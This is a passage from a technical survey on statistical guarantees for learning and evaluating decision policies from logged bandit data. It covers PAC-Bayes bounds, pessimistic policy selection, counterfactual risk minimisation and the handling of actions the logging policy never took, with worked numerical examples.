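In the running example with 100 equally likely rules, λ = 0.01 gives "always B" a bound of 0.497, and an analyst who chose 0.016 before seeing the data would get 0.511. Using a grid of 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 adds ln 5, or about 1.6, to the KL term. The best value on the grid is 0.02, which gives a corrected bound of 0.503. The grid therefore improves the bound by a little under half as much as choosing 0.016 in advance.

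Tuning λ on data may not even improve the bound. Flynn and colleagues compared three ways of setting λ in a Bernstein-type bound and found that a fixed value gave higher bounds than either a grid or a value learned on separate records. Whenever the log was long enough for the bound to be informative, the bound changed little near the best λ, so a reasonable guess gave a bound almost as high.

Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025), in *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits*, start from the observation that, in the Hoeffding-type bound, the best λ depends on the log only through the KL divergence. They cut the possible KL values into cells, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on. For cell k they fix the λ that would be best if the KL divergence were k, and they give that cell an error rate of 6δ/(π²k²), where π is the number 3.14. These shares add up to δ over infinitely many cells.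 (The paper prints π where π² is needed, but a later step has enough slack to absorb the correction.)

Whatever posterior the learner returns, its KL divergence falls in some cell, and the bound for that cell applies. After simplification, with ε as the smallest propensity, the result is

|V(π_Q) − V̂(π_Q)| ≤ (1/ε) · √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(4π/(3δ)) ) / n ).

With the ideal λ, the square root would have 2n in the denominator and ln(2/δ) in the numerator. Not knowing λ therefore multiplies the penalty by about √2 and makes the constant slightly larger. For "always B" with 100 rules, the formula gives a penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.20 for the ideal λ. Much of the difference comes from the simplification, since the unsimplified bound for the cell from 4 to 5 has a penalty of 0.245.

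Gouverneur and colleagues also give a Bernstein-type version, but it requires the KL divergence to be below a limit that is negative for a log like this one, so no policy qualifies. Logarithmic smoothing suits the method less well because its best λ also depends on the sizes of the weighted rewards.

The remaining option is to start from an inequality that contains no such parameter. For two numbers between 0 and 1, let

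kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ).

Rescale each record's contribution to the estimate into a loss between 0 and 1, and write L̂ for the average loss in the log and L for its expected value, both averaged over the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior at once,

kl(L̂‖L) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(ξ/δ) ) / n,

where ξ depends only on n and is about 127 for 10,000 records. Ishikawa and Tamano's Proposition 4 converts this into an explicit lower bound on value for each setting of a parameter γ. All these bounds follow from the same inequality, so they hold together and the analyst can keep the highest.

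The extra ln ξ term loosens the bound as much as tuning over a grid of 127 values would. In the earlier two-treatment calculation with ε = 0.1, the best fixed learning rate gave a bound of 0.23, while Proposition 4 gives at most about 0.13. The Catoni-type bound of 0.487 for "always B" works the same way, so its formula could take a maximum over s.

### Learning the prior from part of the log

A prior fixed before the log existed may be far from any good policy. The analyst can instead learn a prior from the first part of the log and compute the bound on the rest. The proof still holds because the second part did not influence the prior, but the bound's sample size is now only the number of records in that part. Flynn and colleagues note that the analyst may use any method to learn the prior.

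Suppose that a policy has many parameters, and that its prior and posterior are Gaussians with the same spread σ. Training on the whole log moves the centre by 10σ, so the KL divergence is 10²/2 = 50. The trained policy chooses B in almost every context, so its estimated value is 0.60. If λ is chosen in advance to suit this case, the lower bound is 0.386.

Now the analyst uses 5,000 records to learn where to centre the prior. Training on the other 5,000 moves the centre by a further 2σ, so the KL divergence is only 2. If the reward rate is the same in the second half, the bound is 0.500. The penalty depends mainly on the ratio of KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) to the number of records. That ratio falls from 53/10,000 to 5/5,000 because the better prior shrinks the numerator by a factor of more than ten, while the number of records only halves.

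With equal halves and the same estimate, splitting the data improves the bound when the new KL divergence is less than (KL − ln(1/δ))/2, where KL is the original divergence. At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so splitting cannot help if the original divergence is below 3.

The experiments by Flynn and colleagues fit this pattern. In a problem with ten actions and no contexts, the KL divergence from a uniform prior is at most ln 10, about 2.3, and no learned prior raised the bound. In a contextual problem with many parameters, a prior learned on part of the data gave a higher bound and a better policy than a standard Gaussian prior.

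For neural networks, they use the first half of the log to set everything that must be fixed before the bound is computed: the prior, the strength of the penalty used to train it, and the clipping level. They then choose the posterior by maximising the bound on the second half, and report the bound from the same half. This is allowed because only the posterior depends on the second half.

If the analyst doesn't want to set records aside, one option is a list of priors fixed beforehand, with δ divided among them. A typical use is to try several widths for a Gaussian prior. Another is *differential privacy*, a limit on how much any one record can affect the output of a randomised algorithm. An algorithm that picks a prior is η-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by at most e^η. The analyst may use such a prior on the full log after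 replacing ln(1/δ) with

nη²/2 + η √( n ln(4/δ)/2 ) + ln(2/δ).

For 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, η = 0.01 raises this term from 3.0 to 5.7. With η = 0.1 it rises to 68.5, an increase larger than the reduction from removing a KL divergence of 50. Flynn and colleagues found that once η was large enough to make the prior informative, the penalty cancelled the benefit. Their best bounds came from an η so close to 0 that the prior was nearly uninformative.

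### The reward model and the allowance for exaggeration

With Ishikawa and Tamano's joint prior, the analyst can fit the reward model to the same log, but only if the model's parameters are part of the posterior. A single best-fitting model has infinite KL divergence from a continuous prior, so an analyst who wants to use one should fit it on separate records.

The allowance U for exaggerated rewards is harder to tune, because changing U changes the rewards that the bound is about. An analyst who shrinks U until the bound looks good may be removing the allowance exactly where the recorded rewards are misleading. Ishikawa and Tamano call this double overfitting and leave the problem open.

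A separate calibration sample avoids the problem (their Corollary 7) because, conditional on that sample, the logged records are still independent draws from the same population. Every earlier result therefore applies as long as the learned U is valid.

Validity is a demanding condition here because the true benefit must be at least R − U in essentially every case, not just on average. A calibration sample of 1,000 cases with no violations is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with violations in about 0.3% of the population. The corollary therefore needs a further assumption about how large the exaggeration can be.

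### The policy that the certificate covers

A PAC-Bayes certificate covers the Gibbs policy, which draws a new rule from the posterior for each decision. A system that already randomises can deploy this policy. Aouali shows that adding random Gumbel noise to each action's score and choosing the action with the highest result reproduces the softmax policy. Drawing the score parameters from a Gaussian posterior as well gives a *mixed-logit* policy, which PAC-Bayes can certify. The certificate doesn't cover a softmax policy with parameters fixed at their posterior mean, because that is a different policy.

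Users often want a deterministic rule, especially in medicine, where two patients with identical records should probably get the same treatment. In their clinical analysis of alerts for acute kidney injury, Ishikawa and Tamano deployed the rule at the posterior mean. They compared it on held-out patients with the most probable rule and with the Gibbs policy and found almost no difference. That trial could hardly have revealed one, because the estimated values after the correction for exaggeration were 0.905 for alerting nobody and 0.900 for alerting everybody. Ishikawa and Tamano call bounding the loss from replacing the Gibbs policy with a deterministic rule an open challenge.

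Averaging the parameters is safe in some problems. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (2026) certifies a randomised controller and then deploys its average response. The cost is a convex function of the response, so by Jensen's inequality the cost of the average response is no higher than the average cost. A policy's value need not be concave in its parameters, so the same argument does not generally apply. Suppose a rule chooses B when its parameter is above 1 or below −1, and A otherwise. Every rule drawn from a posterior split evenly between 2 and −2 chooses B, but the rule at the mean, 0, chooses A.

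*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) separately bounds the difference between the average and the mean predictor from data. Its bound involves the first and second derivatives of the model's scores, which is awkward for a hard decision rule because its choice changes abruptly when one score exceeds another.

*A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) uses the average error of the randomised classifier to bound the error of a single classifier, and applies the idea to majority votes. For policies, the majority vote is the rule that always takes the Gibbs policy's most likely action. With two actions, a linear score and a Gaussian posterior, this is the same as the rule at the posterior mean.

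The Gibbs policy takes the majority action at least half the time in every context, so the vote's shortfall from the maximum reward of 1 is at most twice the Gibbs policy's shortfall. A lower bound of 0.90 for the Gibbs policy therefore gives 0.80 for the vote, but a bound of 0.50 gives 0. The shortfall nearly doubles in a context where the Gibbs policy picks A 51% of the time, A always earns 0 and B always earns 1. The Gibbs policy's value there is 0.49, and the vote's is 0.

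*Margin-based* bounds improve on this when the posterior is mostly in agreement. If the Gibbs policy takes its most likely action with probability p(x) in context x, then

V(vote) ≥ V(π_Q) − E[ 1 − p(X) ].

The last term contains no rewards, so the analyst can estimate it from fresh contexts alone, which are often plentiful. Suppose the average disagreement is 0.02 in 10,000 fresh contexts. After allowing for sampling error and splitting δ between the two bounds, the analyst subtracts about 0.03 from the Gibbs bound. However, a posterior narrow enough to have little disagreement may also have a larger KL divergence.

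*Disintegrated* bounds cover one rule drawn from the posterior and then kept for every decision. Recall that M(d) measures how much better the log makes rule d look than it is, and that it has mean 1 for each fixed rule. If d is drawn from Q, the average of M(d)·P(d)/Q(d) over both the log and the draw is at most 1. Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ln M(d) ≤ ln( Q(d)/P(d) ) + ln(1/δ).

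The log ratio for the drawn rule replaces the KL divergence, which is the average of that log ratio. In the Gaussian example with a KL divergence of 2, the log ratio has a standard deviation of 2. A draw with a log ratio of 4 and an estimate of 0.60 would have a bound of 0.480, compared with 0.500 for the Gibbs policy. The guarantee assumes one draw, so an analyst who redraws until the bound looks good loses it. The guarantee also doesn't cover the posterior mean, because the analyst calculates it instead of drawing it. Ishikawa and Tamano point out that margin-based and disintegrated methods would need to be extended to handle inverse-propensity weights and a reward model learned at the same time.

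Held-out records avoid these difficulties, because the ordinary bound for a fixed policy covers a deterministic rule directly. In the worked example, if the rule at the centre of the learned prior also has an estimate of 0.60 on the second half, its bound is 0.521, compared with 0.500 for the Gibbs policy. The rule's bound is higher because the rule was not changed after the split, so there is no KL penalty. Adjusting the posterior on the second half gives a better certificate only if it raises the estimate by more than about 0.02.

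## Does choosing the highest lower bound give a good policy?

A poor policy can have a valid lower bound. For example, if a learner returns a policy worth 0.30 with a lower bound of 0.28, the bound is correct even if another policy in the class is worth 0.60. Pessimism, the rule of choosing the policy with the highest lower bound, is meant to give a good policy as well as a valid bound. We can derive conditions under which it does with a short argument.

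### The regret inequality

Let L(π) be the lower bound for policy π, let π̂ be the policy with the highest lower bound, and let π* be the best policy in the class. Suppose all the lower bounds hold at once. Then

V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*).

The first step is the bound for π̂, and the second holds because no policy has a higher bound than π̂. Subtracting from V(π*) gives

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π*).

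The left side is the regret. It is at most the gap between the value of the best policy, π*, and its lower bound, however little data the log contains about the other policies. If the estimate for π* is also within its penalty of the true value, this gap is at most twice that penalty, which is the form Jin and colleagues use. The argument also works with any other policy in place of π*, so if the log covers the best policy badly but a nearly equal one well, pessimism does almost as well as the nearly equal policy.

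In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021), Xiao, Wu and colleagues believe the inequality was already folklore when Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare published a version of it in 2020. The same reasoning underlies older results for bandit algorithms that choose the highest *upper* bound.

Choosing by the highest estimate gives no such guarantee. If π̂ now stands for the policy with the highest estimate, its regret has three parts:

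V(π*) − V(π̂) = [ V(π*) − V̂(π*) ] + [ V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂) ] + [ V̂(π̂) − V(π̂) ].

The first part is the estimation error of one fixed policy. The middle part is never positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate. The last part is how much the estimate overstates the chosen policy's value, and it is subject to the winner's curse. To keep this part small, the analyst needs accurate estimates for every policy the learner might return.

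Suppose two policies have estimated values of 0.60 ± 0.02 and 0.65 ± 0.20, and each range contains the policy's true value. Choosing the highest estimate selects the second policy, whose value may be only 0.45. Pessimism, which means choosing the highest lower bound, selects the first, whose value is at least 0.58. Pessimism has no regret if the first policy is better, but its regret could be as high as 0.27 if the second is better, because the second policy's value could be 0.85 while the first's is 0.58.

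The case for pessimism is stronger when there are many poorly logged candidates. Suppose one policy is worth 0.60 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.01, while 100 others are each worth 0.50 and their estimates have standard errors of 0.10. If the errors are independent and normal, the highest of the 100 estimates averages about 0.75, so choosing the highest estimate almost always picks one of the worse policies. With a Bonferroni correction, the best policy's lower bound is about 0.57, and any of the others has a higher lower bound in fewer than one log in a hundred.

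### Counterfactual risk minimisation

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, built a training method on this idea. It penalises policies whose IPW estimates are noisy. Written for value, their method maximises

V̂_M(π) − λ √( s²(π) / n ),

where V̂_M is the IPW estimate with weights capped at M, and s² is the sample variance of the capped weighted rewards.

The objective comes from a theorem that extends the empirical Bernstein bound to a whole class of policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class satisfies

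V(π) ≥ V̂_M(π) − √( 18 s²(π) Q / n ) − 15MQ / (n − 1), with Q = ln(10N/δ).

N is a *covering number*, roughly the number of policies needed to approximate every policy in the class to within 1/n on any 2n records. For 100 candidates, N is at most 100. In the running example, the theorem then gives "always B" a lower bound of 0.13, while the union bound with logarithmic smoothing gives 0.51.

Swaminathan and Joachims use the theorem to justify the form of the objective but don't use the theorem's constants. They hold out a quarter of the log, try values of λ from a reference value down to a millionth of it, and keep the one whose policy has the highest IPW estimate on the held-out records. In the example with 100 candidates, the theorem would require a multiplier of about 13, plus the last term. With a smaller λ, the objective is no longer a lower bound, so the regret inequality doesn't apply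 either.

The penalty still helped in their experiments, which used logs simulated from four datasets where each example can have several labels. The logging policy was trained on 5% of the examples. Averaged over ten runs, the penalised method made fewer labelling errors than the same method with λ = 0 on all four datasets, but the gains varied a lot. The average number of wrong labels per example fell from 2.81 to 2.20 on one dataset and from 0.921 to 0.918 on another. Classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged only 1.19 and 0.22 wrong labels per example on those two datasets.

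A penalty based on the sample variance can also lead the learner to choose a policy about which the log contains no evidence. A policy that never agrees with the logged actions has an estimate and a sample variance of 0, so its score is 0. If λ is too large, every policy that agrees with some of the log may score below 0, and the learner will then choose the one that never agrees. The same happens if rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. Swaminathan and Joachims warn about both cases.

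### A penalty without a cap on the weights

Jin and colleagues calculate the penalty partly from the propensities of the actions the new policy would take in *every* logged context, whether or not the logging policy took them. A policy therefore can't escape the penalty by disagreeing with the log. They consider deterministic policies and use a doubly robust estimate. The penalty is βD(π), where D(π) is the largest of three measures of noise. The two main ones are

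(1/n) √( Σᵢ 1/μ(π(Xᵢ) | Xᵢ) ) and (1/n) √( Σᵢ Wᵢ² ).

The third involves higher powers of the propensities and is usually smaller. For "always B" in the running example, both main measures are 0.032.

Jin and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β and with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's estimate has an error of at most βD(π). Their inequality is *self-normalised*, meaning here that it compares the error with a measure of noise from the same data instead of a known maximum. (The self-normalised IPW estimate is a different idea.) An unusually large weight increases both the error and the noise measure, so their ratio stays moderate even if the weights have no upper limit. Because the weights are not capped, there is no capping bias, which could otherwise make the regret depend on more than how well the log covers the best policy.

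The multiplier β depends on the size of the policy class, which may be infinite. Jin and colleagues measure this size by the *Natarajan dimension*. A policy class *shatters* a set of contexts if we can assign two different actions to each context so that every way of picking one of the two actions in each context matches some policy in the class. The Natarajan dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

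For example, the rules that choose B when a score exceeds a threshold and A otherwise have a Natarajan dimension of 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds. These rules can assign either action to a single context, so they shatter it. But they can't shatter two contexts. If the scores are 0.3 and 0.7, no threshold gives B to the first context and A to the second. With two actions, the Natarajan dimension is the same as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension from the theory of classification.

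The dimension is useful because it limits how many different policies the class contains as far as the log is concerned. On n contexts with K actions, the policies can produce at most (nK²)ᵈ different patterns of choices. The logarithm of this number plays the same role as the logarithm of the number of candidates in a union bound, and it appears in the multiplier:

β = 10 √( 2( d ln(nK²) + ln(16/δ) ) ).

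By the regret inequality, the learned policy's regret is then at most 2βD(π*). If the logging policy took the best policy's action with probability at least C in every context, this bound shrinks in proportion to √(d/(Cn)), apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier results for choosing the policy with the highest estimated value, such as Kitagawa and Tetenov's (2018), have the same form but replace C with the smallest propensity of any action in any context. If the best actions had propensities of at least 0.5 and some bad action had one of 0.0001, the older bound would be about 70 times as large, apart from constants and logarithms.

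Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. For any learner, some problem with the same C, d and n gives an expected regret of at least 0.12√(d/(Cn)). The upper and lower bounds on regret depend on these three quantities in the same way but differ in size. With 10,000 records, threshold rules and C = 0.1, the lower bound on regret is 0.004. At δ = 0.05, β is about 57, so the penalty for "always B" is 1.81 and the theorem guarantees nothing. An analyst with the same reward rate would need more than 100,000 records to get a lower bound on policy value above 0.

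In their experiments, Jin and colleagues therefore choose β by cross-validation from values no higher than 15. As with counterfactual risk minimisation, tuning β this way loses the guarantee that motivated the method, so certifying the learned policy would require a separate bound computed on fresh records.

A small simulation with five actions and no contexts shows when the penalty matters. When 90% of the log consisted of the best action and 1% of the second best, choosing by estimate often missed the best action because the second best sometimes looked better by chance. Choosing pessimistically corrected this. When 80% of the log consisted of the second-best action and only 10% of the best, both methods tended to miss the best action, but the pessimistic method chose the second best. When the log covered all five actions equally, the two methods did about equally well.

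The results were less favourable in some simulations with contexts. When the logging policy alternated between favouring good and bad actions, a small penalty helped but a large one could do harm. When the log rarely contained good actions, both methods did badly.

Jin and colleagues then turned 33 classification datasets into simulated logs, collected by an algorithm that gradually stopped trying actions with low estimated rewards. Pessimism beat choosing the policy with the highest estimated value on many of the datasets. Its advantage was clearest when the smallest propensities could fall quickly, and slight when they fell slowly. This matches the theory, in which the regret bound for choosing by estimated value depends on the worst-logged actions.

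### Goals other than the average reward

A doctor may prefer a treatment with a slightly lower average benefit if it avoids very bad outcomes. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* extends the regret argument to such goals. The method estimates the whole distribution of rewards under each policy, meaning the probability that the reward is at most t for every number t. From that distribution it calculates a measure such as the mean adjusted for variance or the *conditional value at risk*, which is an average over one tail of the distribution.

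The extension requires small errors in the distribution to cause only small errors in the goal. A goal is *Lipschitz* with constant ℓ if changing each of these probabilities by at most r changes the goal by at most ℓr. If r(π) bounds the error in policy π's estimated distribution, and these bounds hold for all policies at once, then subtracting ℓr(π) from the estimated goal gives a lower bound on the true goal. Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound gives a regret of at most 2ℓr(π*), by the same steps as before.

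The regret bound shrinks at the same rate for general risk goals as for average rewards, but its constant can be much larger. The paper's conclusion that general risk goals are statistically no harder is therefore true only of the rate. With rewards between 0 and 1, ℓ is 1 for the average reward and 20 for the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. Even for the average reward, the simplest version of the penalty is about 1.4 for "always B" in the running example with threshold rules, so the bound is uninformative for a log of that length. The paper contains no experiments.

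It also gives a lower bound on regret with the same rate. The argument assumes that the best policy has a better reward distribution at every t. This doesn't follow in general from having the highest value of the goal, but it does when rewards are only 0 or 1.

### Selection experiments

Sakhi and colleagues tested pessimism on four candidates: the logging policy, a nearly ideal policy, and two policies trained on part of the log, one to maximise the IPW estimate and the other to maximise the self-normalised estimate. They used the 11 datasets from their tests of tightness with ten random seeds each, for 110 scenarios. In every scenario, the rewards were noisy and the logging policy favoured wrong actions in some contexts. The researchers compared the candidates on a part of the log not used for training and measured their true values on the remaining examples.

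Choosing by the IPW or self-normalised estimate sometimes picked a policy worse than the logging policy, especially on small datasets, but choosing by a lower bound never did. Among the lower bounds, logarithmic smoothing picked the best policy most often, about as often as the self-normalised estimate. The other bounds were more conservative and more often picked a policy that was better than the logging policy but not the best.

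Finding no failures in 110 scenarios is good evidence, but not proof, that failures are very rare. Even if the scenarios were independent, the failure rate could be as high as 2.7% at 95% confidence. The list also always included a nearly ideal policy, which makes the task easier than choosing among several mediocre ones.

Kuzborskij and colleagues ran a similar test with three candidates, one nearly ideal and two trained on the logged data. On eight real datasets, choosing by their Efron–Stein bound gave average rewards of 0.90 or 0.91. Choosing by a doubly robust estimate gave 0.21 to 0.91, and choosing by a lower bound whose error rate approaches δ only in large samples gave 0.21 to 0.71. In a separate simulation, this last bound was very close to the true value on average but exceeded it too often when δ was small.

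The same tests show that choosing by a loose lower bound can be worse than choosing by estimate. One of the competing bounds applied the empirical Bernstein inequality to implicit exploration weights. On artificial data, selection by this bound earned 0.71 on average with 5,000 records and 0.90 with 20,000, while selection by the doubly robust estimate earned 0.90 and 0.95. Another bound gave no usable number on seven of the eight real datasets. For two of those datasets, the researchers had to raise δ from 0.01 to 0.05 because every finite-sample bound was uninformative at the lower value.

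The Efron–Stein bound did well here even though it was, on average, the loosest in the later tightness tests by Sakhi and colleagues. Selection depends only on how the candidates' bounds rank, so a bound that is too low by a similar amount for every candidate can still lead to the right choice.

### Staying close to the logging policy

Pessimism favours policies that resemble the logging policy, because their penalties are low. In the running example, suppose "always A" has an estimate of 0.55. With normal bounds and δ split between the two policies, the lower bounds are 0.539 for "always A" and 0.553 for "always B", so the pessimistic choice is B. With 1,000 records and the same reward rates, the bounds are 0.516 and 0.453, so the choice is A. If the estimates are close to the truth, the shorter log leads to the worse policy.

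This can be what the analyst wants, since a switch to B would be hard to justify on the shorter log. But it also makes pessimism slow to find improvements that require a large change. The regret bound that Sakhi and colleagues prove for selection is larger when the best candidate is further from the logging policy.

### When the penalty is the same for every policy

The penalty is sometimes the same for every policy. With logarithmic smoothing and a fixed λ, it is ln(1/δ)/(λn), and correcting for the number of candidates lowers all the bounds equally. The policy with the highest lower bound is therefore the one with the highest smoothed estimate, whatever δ is. The same is true of implicit exploration with a fixed γ and, as Sakhi and colleagues point out, of any method that covers a large class by adding the same complexity term for every policy.

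The smoothed estimate is still pessimistic, because smoothing lowers the estimate more for policies with large weights. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 records, it lowers "always B" from 0.600 to 0.572 and "always A" only from 0.550 to 0.547. With 1,000 records and λ = 1/√1,000, the smoothed estimates are 0.521 for B and 0.541 for A. B therefore has the higher smoothed estimate with the longer log and A with the shorter one, as with the normal bounds.

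Selection in this form is simple because the analyst doesn't need to calculate a variance or know the full logging policy. The analyst does need the penalty to certify a lower bound on the selected policy's value. In PAC-Bayes, the penalty also affects which policy the learner chooses, because its KL term depends on the posterior.

### Is pessimism the best rule?

Xiao and colleagues dispute the claim that pessimism is the optimal way to learn from a log. They study the simplest case, in which there are no contexts and action i appears nᵢ times. They consider every rule that picks the action with the highest value of

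average reward + α/√nᵢ.

A negative α gives pessimism, zero selects the action with the highest estimate, and a positive α gives *optimism*, which favours the actions with the fewest records. Xiao and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible for any α within a certain range around zero, so pessimism is no better than optimism by this standard.

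The policies with estimates of 0.60 ± 0.02 and 0.65 ± 0.20 show how this can happen. Under pessimism, the analyst chooses the first, which could be worth up to 0.27 less than the second. The second could be worth at most 0.17 less than the first, since the first is worth at most 0.62 and the second at least 0.45. With two candidates and symmetric ranges, choosing the higher estimate always gives the smaller worst-case regret. Choosing the highest lower bound instead maximises the value that the analyst can guarantee.

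Xiao and colleagues also show that any rule that does well on some problems does arbitrarily worse on others than a rule suited to them. For example, if the log contains mostly good actions, a pessimistic rule picks a good one, while an optimistic rule may pick an untried bad one. If the log contains mostly bad actions, the pessimistic rule picks a bad one and the optimistic rule picks a good one.

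This does not contradict the lower bound that Jin and colleagues prove, because they consider only problems in which the log covers the best policy to a given degree. Xiao and colleagues include problems in which the best action has the fewest records, and no rule can do well on all of those.

One argument for pessimism is that optimism needs more unusual conditions to do better, because the log has to cover the bad actions well and neglect the good ones. If the well-covered actions are a random subset of k actions, the regret bound for pessimism is lower than the one for optimism with probability at least 1 − 1/k. In simulations with two actions, pessimism and optimism each had the lowest regret about half the time, and pessimism's share grew as k increased. A real logging policy is unlikely to choose its actions at random, and if people who knew something about the problem designed it,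 it probably favours good ones.

In the second argument, Xiao and colleagues divide regret by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when it is already known which action is best. By this measure, pessimism is within a factor of about √(ln n) of the best achievable, while the other two rules can be arbitrarily worse. But the measure favors pessimism, because it gives little weight to large regret when the log contains little evidence about the best action.

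An analyst who will deploy a policy only if its simultaneous lower bound exceeds a threshold has a simpler reason to choose the policy with the highest bound. If any policy in the class passes this test, that one does. The policy with the highest estimated value can fail the test even when another policy would pass.

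## What if the log never shows an action the policy would take?

In the running example, the logging policy chose between A and B. Suppose a third action, C, was available but the logging policy never took it. A new policy takes C in 20% of contexts and B in the rest. The log contains rewards for B but none for C. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims point out in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) that such gaps are common in large systems. A recommender with a big catalogue may give most items no chance of appearing, and designers tend to rule out actions they expect to perform badly.

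### Three conditions on the logging policy

*Absolute continuity* of the target policy with respect to the logging policy, written π ≪ μ, is the weakest of three conditions that rule out such gaps. It requires π(a | x) = 0 wherever μ(a | x) = 0, but the logging policy may still take actions that the target policy avoids. Under this condition, the IPW estimate is right on average for this one target policy.

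*Positivity* requires μ(a | x) > 0 for every action in every context. Every possible policy π is then absolutely continuous with respect to the logging policy (π ≪ μ), so the estimate is right on average for whatever policy a learner returns. Positivity and absolute continuity are equivalent for policies that give every action some probability in every context, such as the softmax policies that neural networks often produce.

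*Strict positivity* requires μ(a | x) ≥ ε for some constant ε > 0. Every importance weight is then at most 1/ε. This provides the finite range that the Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities require and keeps the standard deviation of the estimate at or below 1/√(εn).

Positivity and strict positivity differ only when there are infinitely many contexts or actions. Suppose each context has a score X, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the logging policy chooses B with probability X. Positivity holds for B because every context has a positive chance of B, but strict positivity fails because no constant ε > 0 lies below all these chances. The IPW estimate for "always B" is still right on average, but its variance is infinite because the average squared weight, E[1/X], is infinite. Logarithmic smoothing and implicit exploration still give valid lower bounds, while the normal approximation fails.

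Many results require strict positivity for only some actions. Thomas combines records from several logging policies, and his proof that the estimate converges to the true value requires propensities of at least ε only for actions the target policy takes. Jin and colleagues showed that pessimistic learning needs good coverage only of the best policy's actions.

### Coverage of actions and coverage of rules

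PAC-Bayes also requires the posterior to be absolutely continuous with respect to the prior, Q ≪ P. This is the same mathematical relation as π ≪ μ, but it applies to distributions over rules and concerns how much searching among those rules loosens the bound, rather than whether the log has information about the policy's actions.

Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose the log has no C records, the prior gives probability one half to "always B" and one half to "always C", and the posterior puts all its probability on "always C". The KL divergence is only ln 2, so the penalty for searching over policies is small, but the log has no information about the chosen policy. The estimate is 0, and with λ = 0.01 and 10,000 records, the PAC-Bayes bound from logarithmic smoothing is −0.037.

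PAC-Bayes can fail to certify a policy even when the log covers every action the policy would take. One example is the rule that chooses B above a threshold of exactly 0.375. If the logging policy took A and B with probability at least 0.1 each in every context, no importance weight exceeds 10 and the log has plenty of information about this rule. But PAC-Bayes can't certify it under a uniform prior on thresholds, because a point mass at 0.375 has infinite KL divergence from that prior.

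More records from the same logging policy would not fix either problem. Spreading the posterior or holding out records avoids the infinite KL divergence without new data, but neither produces a record of C.

In Ishikawa and Tamano's bound for two treatments, poor coverage of actions increases the penalty more than a wider search does. With 10,000 records, ε = 0.1 and a KL divergence of ln 100, the penalty is 0.37. Halving ε raises it to 0.76, while going from 100 equally likely rules to 10,000 raises it only to 0.47, if the analyst tunes the learning rate for each case.

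### Why a missing action only lowers the IPW estimate

The policy described earlier takes C in 20% of contexts and B in the rest. Suppose B earns 0.6 on average in every context. Of the 1,000 B records, about 800 come from contexts where the new policy also chooses B, and about 480 of these earned a reward. Each has a weight of 10, so the estimate is 4,800/10,000 = 0.48. As the log grows, the estimate approaches 0.48 regardless of what C earns. But the policy's true value is 0.48 if C always earns 0, and 0.68 if C always earns 1.

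The general result follows from the calculation that showed the IPW estimate to be right on average. Write r(x, a) for the average reward of action a in context x. Only actions with a positive propensity can appear in the log, so

E[W R] = E[ Σ π(a | X) r(X, a), over actions with μ(a | X) > 0 ]

= V(π) − E[ Σ π(a | X) r(X, a), over actions with μ(a | X) = 0 ].

The last term is the reward the policy would earn from actions the logging policy never takes. If rewards can't be negative, neither can this term, so the expected estimate is at most V(π). Sachdeva and colleagues derive the same formula for the bias. Thomas proves the inequality for sequences of decisions too, and concludes that lower bounds based on the IPW estimate remain valid without absolute continuity.

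The proof for logarithmic smoothing relied on the ratio (1 + λZ)/(1 + λV(π)) having mean 1, where Z is the weighted reward. With missing actions, the mean of Z is at most V(π), so the ratio has mean at most 1. Markov's inequality requires only this upper bound, so the rest of the proof is unchanged. The PAC-Bayes version also still holds, because the same argument applies to each rule before the proof averages over the prior. A certificate for a learned policy therefore remains valid even if the policy takes actions that were never logged.

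However, the bound becomes looser. For the example policy, it is 0.428 with λ = 0.01, and it would be 0.475 with a million records and λ = 0.001. More records bring the bound closer to 0.48, but it would not reach 0.68 even if C always earned 1.

An upper bound on value doesn't have this protection, so it must allow for the missing actions earning the maximum reward. The analyst therefore needs the *missing mass*, the probability that the policy takes an action the logging policy never takes, which is 0.20 in the example. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected importance weight and the missing mass add up to 1. The 800 matching B records have a weight of 10 each, so the average weight is 0.80 and the estimated missing mass is 0.20, which is correct.

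This check requires only the recorded propensities, but it is noisy. The average weight has a standard deviation of about 0.027 here, so a shortfall of a few hundredths could be chance. The check also can't distinguish impossible actions from very rare ones. For example, the uneven log typically contains no record of weight 1,000, so the average weight for "always B" is about 0.99 even though the logging policy could take B everywhere. An analyst who knows the full logging policy can calculate the missing mass in each logged context directly.

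### Estimates that give the missing action a reward

The IPW estimate leaves out C's contribution, which is equivalent to giving C a reward of 0. This is safe when 0 is the lowest possible reward. But if C can bring a reward of −1, while A and B still bring 0 or 1, the estimate still tends to 0.48, but the policy's value may be as low as 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28.

To correct this, the analyst can subtract the lowest possible reward from every reward before weighting and add it back to the final estimate. In the example, the lowest reward is −1, so the analyst adds 1 to each reward. B's average reward becomes 1.6, and the estimate tends to 0.8 × 1.6 − 1 = 0.28. Thomas uses this shift in one of his estimators for sequences of decisions and proves that the estimator's expected value never exceeds the policy's true value.

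The shift makes the estimate noisier, because B records with no reward now also have a large weighted reward. With λ = 0.01, the lower bound is 0.16. If the analyst knows that only C can bring a negative reward, leaving the logged rewards unshifted and subtracting an upper bound on the missing mass works better. With δ split equally between the two bounds, this gives a lower bound of 0.21.

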